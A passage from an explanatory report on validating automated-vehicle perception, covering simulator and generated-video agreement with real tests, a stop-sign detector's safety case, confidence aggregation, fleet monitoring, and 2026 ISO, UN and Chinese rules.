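However, two simulators that agree can both be wrong. If neither models water drops on the lens, the detector may pass in both and fail in real rain. Different simulators often use the same vehicle data, road maps or graphics software, which makes shared errors more likely. The review concludes that the benefits reported so far do not establish that simulators that agree with each other will also agree with physical tests.

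### Rebuilt drives and generated video

Tests of neural reconstruction from 2025 and 2026 produced very different results, depending on what the researchers compared. *Sim2Val* used a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives this way, and its results for distance to other vehicles and position in the lane had correlations above 0.9 with the real ones. In the AETHER tests, one driving network lost 30% of its detection score on rebuilt images, even along the recorded path. Both results can hold because a car may keep the same distance from other vehicles while its detector misses more of the distant objects. The first result supports using rebuilt drives to estimate average driving behavior. Only the second directly concerns perception, and it is a reason not to use the images to estimate a miss rate without correction.

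Comparing whole drives is still useful for choosing between two kinds of image. In *Cam2Sim*, the rebuilt images resembled the recording more closely than ordinary simulator graphics did, and they also made a network drive more like it had on the real road. Without the driving result, the closer resemblance would have given testers little reason to change simulators.

Generated video is harder to pair with real footage. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a world model that generates the camera view from a first frame and an abstract description of the scene. The paper shows the model's images next to those from NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction software. People can spot obvious flaws by comparing the images, but they can't determine whether a detector would miss the same pedestrians in generated video as in real footage.

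Testers could pair real and generated video by giving the generator the first frame of a real drive and the recorded movements of the car and everyone around it. They would then run the detector on the generated video and on the rest of the recording, and compare the results for each object. The two videos would match best at the start, because as the car moves forward, the generator has to fill in whatever the first frame did not show, such as the wall behind a parked van. A miss caused by a dark coat against that wall could disappear if the generator made the wall white. Testers would therefore have to report agreement for each second of video, and stop using the video once agreement is too low for their purpose.

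### What do the official rules require?

On October 7, 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, the first international standard for judging whether a simulator is good enough to support a safety claim about an automated vehicle (ISO, 2026). It sets out a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments, its term for a simulator together with its models and supporting software. The draft that ISO (2026) listed in March included both open-loop and closed-loop testing in its scope.

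Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that the scheme covers three levels. For a stop-sign detector, they might lead to questions like these:

| Level | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Performance of the simulator | Does the detector miss the same signs in real and simulated images? |
| Development process | Who checked the camera model, and did they repeat the check after the last update? |
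| Use | Do the planned tests stay within the weather and distances that someone compared with real data? |

The third level matters because an accurate simulator can still produce misleading evidence. For example, a camera model that engineers have checked only in daylight is a poor basis for claims about night driving.

ISO/PAS 34506 appeared shortly after the adoption of UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, two sets of rules for automated driving systems. According to Highways News, these rules require manufacturers to combine evidence from virtual, track and real-world tests and to show that their test environments are credible and fit for purpose. A manufacturer can use the standard to support that evidence but must still meet the regulation's own requirements.

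An amendment from June 2026, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), proposed a paragraph on simulation toolchains, the sets of programs that together produce a simulated result. UNECE is the UN commission that hosts the forum responsible for these rules. Under the proposal, manufacturers must document the scope of each toolchain and identify its limitations. For the new front camera, such a record might contain the following:

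| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate the average miss rate for stop signs |
| Comparison with real data | 2,000 encounters in dry weather and light rain, up to 80 meters |
| Agreement | 36 of 40 real misses reproduced |
| Repeatability | Same result in ten runs for 98% of encounters |
| Limitations | Not compared in fog or snow, or with a dirty lens; no evidence about miss rates near 1 in 10,000 |

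A reviewer can use the record to reject a claim about snow, but the manufacturer still has to argue that 36 out of 40 is good enough. Japan's representative told the UN forum that the draft rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report that accompanies UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). That guidance covers credibility frameworks for simulation, but it is not final. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption.

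The approach is reasonable because no single limit could suit every use. A simulator that reproduces half of the real misses may be very useful for finding faults but nearly useless for estimating how often they occur. However, the approach leaves the manufacturer to choose the measure of agreement, the number of pairs, the tolerance between repeated runs, and how far conditions can differ from those tested before a result stops being valid. A manufacturer could make its simulator look excellent by choosing image similarity, easy scenarios and a generous tolerance.

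Lambertenghi and colleagues note in their 2026 review that earlier UNECE guidelines recommended comparing virtual with physical tests and justifying any extension beyond the compared scenarios. Researchers still have to turn these aims into measurable criteria. The review also describes a virtual-testing protocol from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test program. The protocol checks a simulation model against physical tests but permits idealized perception, so a car can qualify without anyone testing how its detector responds to a simulated camera image.

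Simulation methods are also changing quickly. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a self-driving company that contributed to ISO/PAS 34506, told Highways News that he looked forward to the standard covering the latest advances in simulation. A manufacturer that uses generated video may therefore have to work out much of the comparison with real data on its own, and decide after each generator update which earlier comparisons are still valid.

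## How is the evidence joined into a safety case, and what do regulators ask for?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. For a car, it must explain why results such as a clean dataset, a low measured miss rate and a simulator that matches real driving show that the car is safe. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is true or false. Evidence is a record that establishes facts, such as a test result, and an argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

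One small piece of the stop-sign detector's safety case might look like this:

- Claim: the detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 stop signs.
- Evidence: it found every sign in 30,000 encounters.
- Argument: if the encounters are independent and typical of the road, a detector at the limit would pass this test only 5% of the time.

The claim could be false even if the evidence is accurate. If all 30,000 encounters came from one dry summer, the argument fails because the sample does not represent a year of driving.

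In conventional engineering, once engineers have validated a system against fixed requirements, its safety case changes little until the design does. Lee and colleagues argue that safety cases for AI systems need continual updates, because developers discover much of the systems' behavior only after training. They write mainly about generative AI, and a detector with frozen weights behaves more consistently than a chatbot, but each retraining is still a design change.

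### The stop-sign argument from end to end

Hawkins builds the argument for the stop-sign detector in five fragments, one after each stage of development:

| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The three safety requirements keep the risk acceptable | Safety analysis of the vehicle, permitted misses per 1,000 miles, braking distances |
| Performance targets | A detector with an mAP of at least 0.90 in all listed conditions meets those requirements | Calculation that relates box overlap to distance |
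| Data | The datasets suit the vehicle and UK roads | Checks against five data requirements |
| Model selection | The chosen model has the best balance of missed and false signs | Development log, internal test results |
| Verification | The chosen model meets the targets on independent data | Tests on data prepared by people outside the development team |

Meeting the performance targets does not show that the safety requirements are met, because a detector can score 0.90 mAP and still miss too many signs or misplace them. A good result in the last row therefore shows only that the detector has a good mAP.

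The example also stops before the detector goes into the car. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to test the integrated system too and confirm that it meets its safety requirements inside the vehicle. In Hawkins's design, other software adjusts each image before it reaches the detector and may reject a dark or noisy one. The detector's results then go into an object database of limited capacity, which has to merge or discard some objects and so could drop a sign that the detector found in every frame.

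### German roads, another camera and a truck's weights

The recordings came only from Germany, although the car is for UK roads. Removing signs that the UK does not use could not supply the British signs missing from German roads. The data requirements call for equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations, but the check Hawkins describes rebalances only the classes already in the German data.

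The problem is smaller for stop signs, since both countries use a red octagon with the word "STOP". But traffic in the UK drives on the left, so signs usually appear on the other side of the image. Mirroring the German images would move the signs to that side but reverse the word. Speed limits are riskier because a "50" in a red ring means 50 km/h in Germany and 50 mph, or about 80 km/h, in the UK. Even if the detector could classify every such sign correctly, a planner set up for German roads would still choose the wrong speed.

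The camera requirement is stricter than the check the engineers made. It says the images must be representative of the target vehicle's camera, including its type and mounting position. The recordings came from a different camera, which the engineers accepted because its performance was comparable and its resolution identical. But resolution alone does not determine how many pixels a sign covers. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, a stop sign 75 centimeters across and 80 meters away covers about 16 pixels if the lens has a 60-degree field of view, but only 9 if it has a 90-degree one. A detector tested with the narrower lens might miss signs seen through the wider one at 80 meters, the distance where the requirement begins.

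The engineers also started training from the weights of a network for an autonomous truck, reasoning that the two vehicles encounter sufficiently similar scenes. If that assumption is wrong, a good verification test would expose the poor starting point. A more serious risk is that the truck's network was trained on some of the verification images. This could happen even when separate people prepare the verification data, so someone should compare the images with the truck's training data.

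All three weaknesses have the same remedy, which is to record verification data on UK roads with the target vehicle's own camera.

### Generated rain in training and testing

The engineers used generative AI to add glare and extra heavy rain to the German recordings. For the verification data, they again altered existing images to create difficult conditions that they could not find in real recordings.

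If the same software generated the rain for training and testing, the detector may have learned what generated rain looks like. Suppose it finds 97% of signs in generated rain but 80% in real rain. A test with generated rain would give 97%, and the people who prepared it might not notice the problem even if they were completely independent of the developers. Hawkins has people check a random sample of the AI-generated images, but an image can look right to a person and still contain patterns that make the detector's task easier.

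If engineers make a foggy verification image by altering a clear training image, the detector has already been trained on the same sign and background. They can avoid this by altering only recordings that they have kept out of development.

When real images of heavy rain are scarce, engineers should save most of them for verification and train on generated ones. This may make the detector slightly worse, but the engineers will know how well it works in real rain.

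### How much confidence does the whole argument deserve?

Reviewers can use a sample to calculate how confident to be in some links of the safety case. If they check 300 randomly chosen boxes and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the boxes are wrong. No such calculation exists for the claim that a truck and a car meet similar scenes, so an expert can only give an opinion, perhaps "90% sure".

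It is tempting to multiply these numbers. If reviewers are 95% confident in each of the five claims, the product is 0.95⁵ = 0.77. This is correct if the doubts are independent, but they may not be. If the team misunderstood UK roads, for instance, the requirements, the data and the verification could all be wrong together. Without any assumption about independence, the confidence C that all the claims are true can lie anywhere within these limits, where cᵢ is the confidence in claim i:

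1 − Σ(1 − cᵢ) ≤ C ≤ min(cᵢ)

For five claims at 95% each, C is between 0.75 and 0.95. At 90% each, C is between 0.50 and 0.90, and the product is 0.59. Multiplying the confidences is always valid if each one is the confidence in a claim given that the earlier claims are true, but people rarely estimate confidence that way.

The product also depends on how finely the claims are divided. Splitting each of the five claims into two, with 95% confidence in every part, lowers it to 0.60 although nobody has learned anything new about the car. The numbers being multiplied also mean different things, because an expert's 90% is a degree of belief and the 95% from a statistical test is not. And the product doesn't account for a claim that nobody thought to include, such as one about the object database.

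The best reason to multiply the confidence in each step of a safety argument is that reviewers can see when many fairly good steps add up to a weak argument. The product should not serve as a pass mark, because a low one shows that the argument for the car's safety is weak, not that the car is dangerous. The reasons behind each number are more useful than the product because engineers can use them to decide what to test next. For example, if confidence in a step is 90% because nobody has compared the two cameras, engineers can run that comparison.

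### What should counter-evidence change?

The stop-sign example contains counter-evidence. The detector must keep an mAP of 0.90 in every listed level of fog, but it did so only up to a haze setting of 0.5. Unless "high fog" corresponds to a setting of 0.5 or less, the claim is false despite good results in rain. Hawkins notes that such a finding may lead to more data, a different design or a narrower operating range.

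Limiting the car to light fog requires a new claim that the car can tell when the fog is too thick, and a limit in units the car can measure. If a setting of 0.5 means that a sign 80 meters away keeps half its contrast, visibility is about 350 meters. Drivers would hardly call that thick fog, so the car would have to stop operating on many mornings when people drive normally.

The verification was also supposed to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. A fixed mAP of 0.90 cannot show this without results from human drivers, and the example includes none. Testers could collect these results by showing drivers the same foggy images for as long as the signs would be in view on the road.

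Other counter-evidence weakens the supporting evidence without refuting the claim. Suppose an audit finds that annotators skipped signs behind branches. The measured miss rate can no longer support the claim, but the detector's true miss rate may still be within the limit. The engineers need to correct the labels and score the detector again before they decide whether to retrain it.

Results from the road can refute a claim. If the claimed limit is 1 miss in 10,000 and the fleet passes 1 million signs, a detector exactly at the limit would miss about 100, give or take 20. A count of 110 is compatible with the claim, but a count of 160 would refute it, whatever the tests before release showed. Engineers would then have to withdraw the claim and every claim that depends on it until they find the cause.

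### Rules for data and rules for vehicles

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) contains the most direct requirements for perception data in road vehicles. Developers must define the dataset lifecycle, trace each requirement, and carry out a safety analysis of their datasets, looking for shortcomings, their causes and the harm they could do. For the stop-sign detector, the analysis might find that the dataset has little heavy rain because the recording cars stayed in the garage during storms, so the detector may miss signs in rain. The developers could then send the cars out in storms or keep the automated car off the road in heavy rain.

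The specification offers principles for a project-specific argument, but it does not state how many images are enough or how many wrong labels are too many. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too widely and change too quickly for detailed requirements. That is a fair reason, but a company could follow every step and still choose limits that are too lenient.

The UN rules require assessment of the whole vehicle and the manufacturer's processes. A UN forum adopted them on June 24, 2026 (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). They apply to systems that do all the driving within their ODD, including those that may ask a person to take over. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers need an audited safety management system covering the driving system's whole life, continuous monitoring after release and a data recorder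 in each vehicle, in addition to the virtual, track and road tests. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that an authority reviews the safety case and audits whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Regulators set no required recall for pedestrians, so a detector's dataset matters only as evidence in the safety case. Definitions can still affect what the detector has to find. In May 2026, regulators discussed a proposal to count animals as road users, and some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The draft already described animals' behavior in as much detail as pedestrians', and the experts postponed the decision.

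The June vote produced two texts with different legal effects. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries, including the United States and China, can choose to turn into national law. Regulation No. 185, which is still a draft, would bind the countries that apply it, and they would recognize each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying treaty on July 30, 2026, starting a six-month objection period. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on January 30, 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties have objected by then. It will not apply in countries that object or declare that they do not intend to apply it. UN News's June forecast that the rules would take effect in roughly a month was therefore wrong for No. 185.

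China's mandatory standard for cars, buses and trucks, GB 44721-2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 1, 2027, and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The published summary of the standard describes how a vehicle must behave. For example, if a person fails to take over when asked, the vehicle must try to stop safely at the roadside and switch on its hazard lights. According to UNECE's session report, China's representative told a UN working party that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

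Sifakis told 肖 that China's approach of setting rules and testing compliance may slow the technology but will be an advantage in the long run. He contrasted it with the United States, where manufacturers usually publish their own statistics and there is no clear rule for proving safety. Clear rules make results easier to compare, but a compliance test on the whole vehicle has the same limits as any other test with few encounters.

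EASA's data objectives for aviation are more detailed than any of the vehicle rules, but they are only guidance, and EASA is still revising them.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Rules for perception data |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Voluntary specification | Yes, but no required amounts |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Draft, open to objections until January 30, 2027 | Only indirectly, through the safety case |
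| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted template for national laws | Only indirectly, through the safety case |
| GB 44721-2026 | Published; applies to new types from July 1, 2027 | Main published provisions concern the vehicle's behavior |
| EASA concept paper | Guidance under revision | Yes, in the most detail |

Judging the whole vehicle lets manufacturers choose their own sensors and software, and it catches failures that arise from interactions between components. It also leaves each authority to decide whether the perception evidence is good enough. The UN's draft guidance on the safety case will help them decide, but it adds no new obligations, according to UNECE. British officials have also found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment method, and vice versa, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

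Some governments want more specific rules for AI. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run an AI management system covering data, model development, testing and updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Japan wants regulators to examine systems in which a single network does everything from perception to driving decisions. Such a network doesn't output a list of objects for testers to score, so most of the evidence about missed pedestrians or signs would have to come from the vehicle's behavior.

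### After retraining, a new camera or a new city

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a document on AI for the UN's vehicle regulators treats every retrained model as a new version that must be verified, validated and assessed again. The document also states that regulated safety systems do not learn while in use. This helps a safety case because all cars with the same release have the same weights.

How much of the old evidence survives depends on what has changed:

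| Change | What can usually stay | What engineers must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Requirements, ODD, labels, and verification data that developers have not seen | All detector tests, a comparison with the old release on the same encounters, tests with the planner |
| New camera | ODD and most safety requirements | Recordings, sensor model, comparison of simulated with real images, all detector tests |
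| New city | Camera model and tests of conditions that both cities share | ODD, list of signs and road users, shares of each condition, a random sample of local encounters |

Moving a detector to a new city can change the requirement it must meet. If one miss is permitted per 1,000 miles and the old city has 200 stop signs over that distance, the detector may miss 0.5% of signs. If the new city has 600 signs per 1,000 miles, the limit falls to 0.17%, so a detector that misses 0.3% of signs no longer passes.

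Lee and colleagues point out that companies often depend on AI models that someone else can update without notice. If such a model produces the reference labels, an update can change a detector's score even if the detector hasn't changed. The safety case should therefore record the labeler's version along with the detector's.

A company that retrains every two weeks produces 26 releases a year, and a full approval procedure for each would be impractical. The Dutch proposal would replace new approvals for model updates with audits of the company's processes. That could work for small changes if the authority agrees beforehand which tests each release must pass and which results would trigger a full review. Auditing processes alone would be too weak, because a well-organized company can still release a detector that is worse than the last one.

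A safety case is also harder to make when the perception software comes from a supplier. Britain has suggested that authorities could approve an automated driving system separately from the vehicle, so a supplier would not have to repeat the assessment for every model of car. The proposal lists drawbacks, including withheld information and unclear legal responsibility. The car maker would need to know the camera position, braking performance and ODD that the supplier assumed, because a change in any of them could invalidate the supplier's evidence.

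### How does monitoring update the case?

Engineers can pair each claim in a safety case with a measurement that would show the claim was wrong. For the stop-sign detector, they could record the distance at which the car first detects each sign and track the share of signs it detects too late for a comfortable stop. A rise in that share from 0.2% to 0.4% after an update would be a warning long before a collision.

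Missed objects are hard to find because they don't appear in the car's detections. Engineers can look for them by comparing those detections with a map of stop signs, with later frames from the same drive, or with the detections of other cars on the same street. Each method has gaps. For instance, a map can't reveal that the car missed a temporary sign at roadworks.

The European Commission has examined warning signs of this kind, which it calls leading indicators. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission's researchers used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large American study of human drivers. They tested how well the gap to the vehicle ahead and the time to a collision separated crashes from normal driving. The gap scored 0.883 and the time to a collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that the gap would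 look more dangerous in a randomly chosen crash than in a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

That is good enough to reveal a trend across a fleet but not to judge single events. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of crashes and goes off in 20% of normal stretches, and that 10 of 1 million stretches end in a crash. It will flag 8 crashes and about 200,000 harmless stretches. A missed object causes a worse problem, because a car that calculates the gap from its own detections will record a clear road if it fails to detect the vehicle ahead.

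Monitoring can also show that a claim is missing from the safety case. For example, after a Waymo car drove into a flooded road in April 2026, engineers could have looked for the claim the event contradicted. If no claim covered judging water depth, they needed to add one, with its own evidence, as well as change the software.

The Commission has proposed that the UN rules specify how monitoring findings lead to corrections and to a review of the approval. It also wants manufacturers to have a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. Both would strengthen the rules, because a report of missed signs is of little use unless someone has decided beforehand how many misses justify stopping the cars.

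### Are other road users part of the test?

Magnus Eriksson of Lund University argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026) that European regulators have moved part of the testing onto public roads. The article examines the European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving, not the newer UN rules, and identifies three changes from traditional vehicle approval: an ODD limits where the car may drive, scenario tests judge the behavior of the whole system instead of its components, and monitoring after sale makes testing harder to separate from use. Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty about these cars, and that members of the public have become subjects in a growing laboratory.

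In the recitals of its 2022 regulation, the European Union explains that automated driving systems are too complex to assess through tests alone, so manufacturers must also provide documentation. The documentation must show that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime.

The statistics support both sides. Test drives alone cannot establish a low death rate before cars go on sale, so some uncertainty will remain at approval. A regulator who insisted on removing that uncertainty first would never approve a car, even one that would save lives. But Eriksson is right that some of the remaining risk falls on people who did not agree to it, such as pedestrians, as well as on passengers who chose to ride in a robotaxi.

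Regulators cannot avoid this exposure, but they can limit it by restricting fleet size. Suppose a hidden fault causes one injury crash every 5 million miles, each car drives 50,000 miles a year, and engineers need a month to fix the fault after they recognize it. If the cars stay on the road during that month, a fleet of 100 will cause about 0.08 more crashes and a fleet of 10,000 about eight. An authority could approve the small fleet first and allow more cars only after the monitoring results meet limits set in advance.
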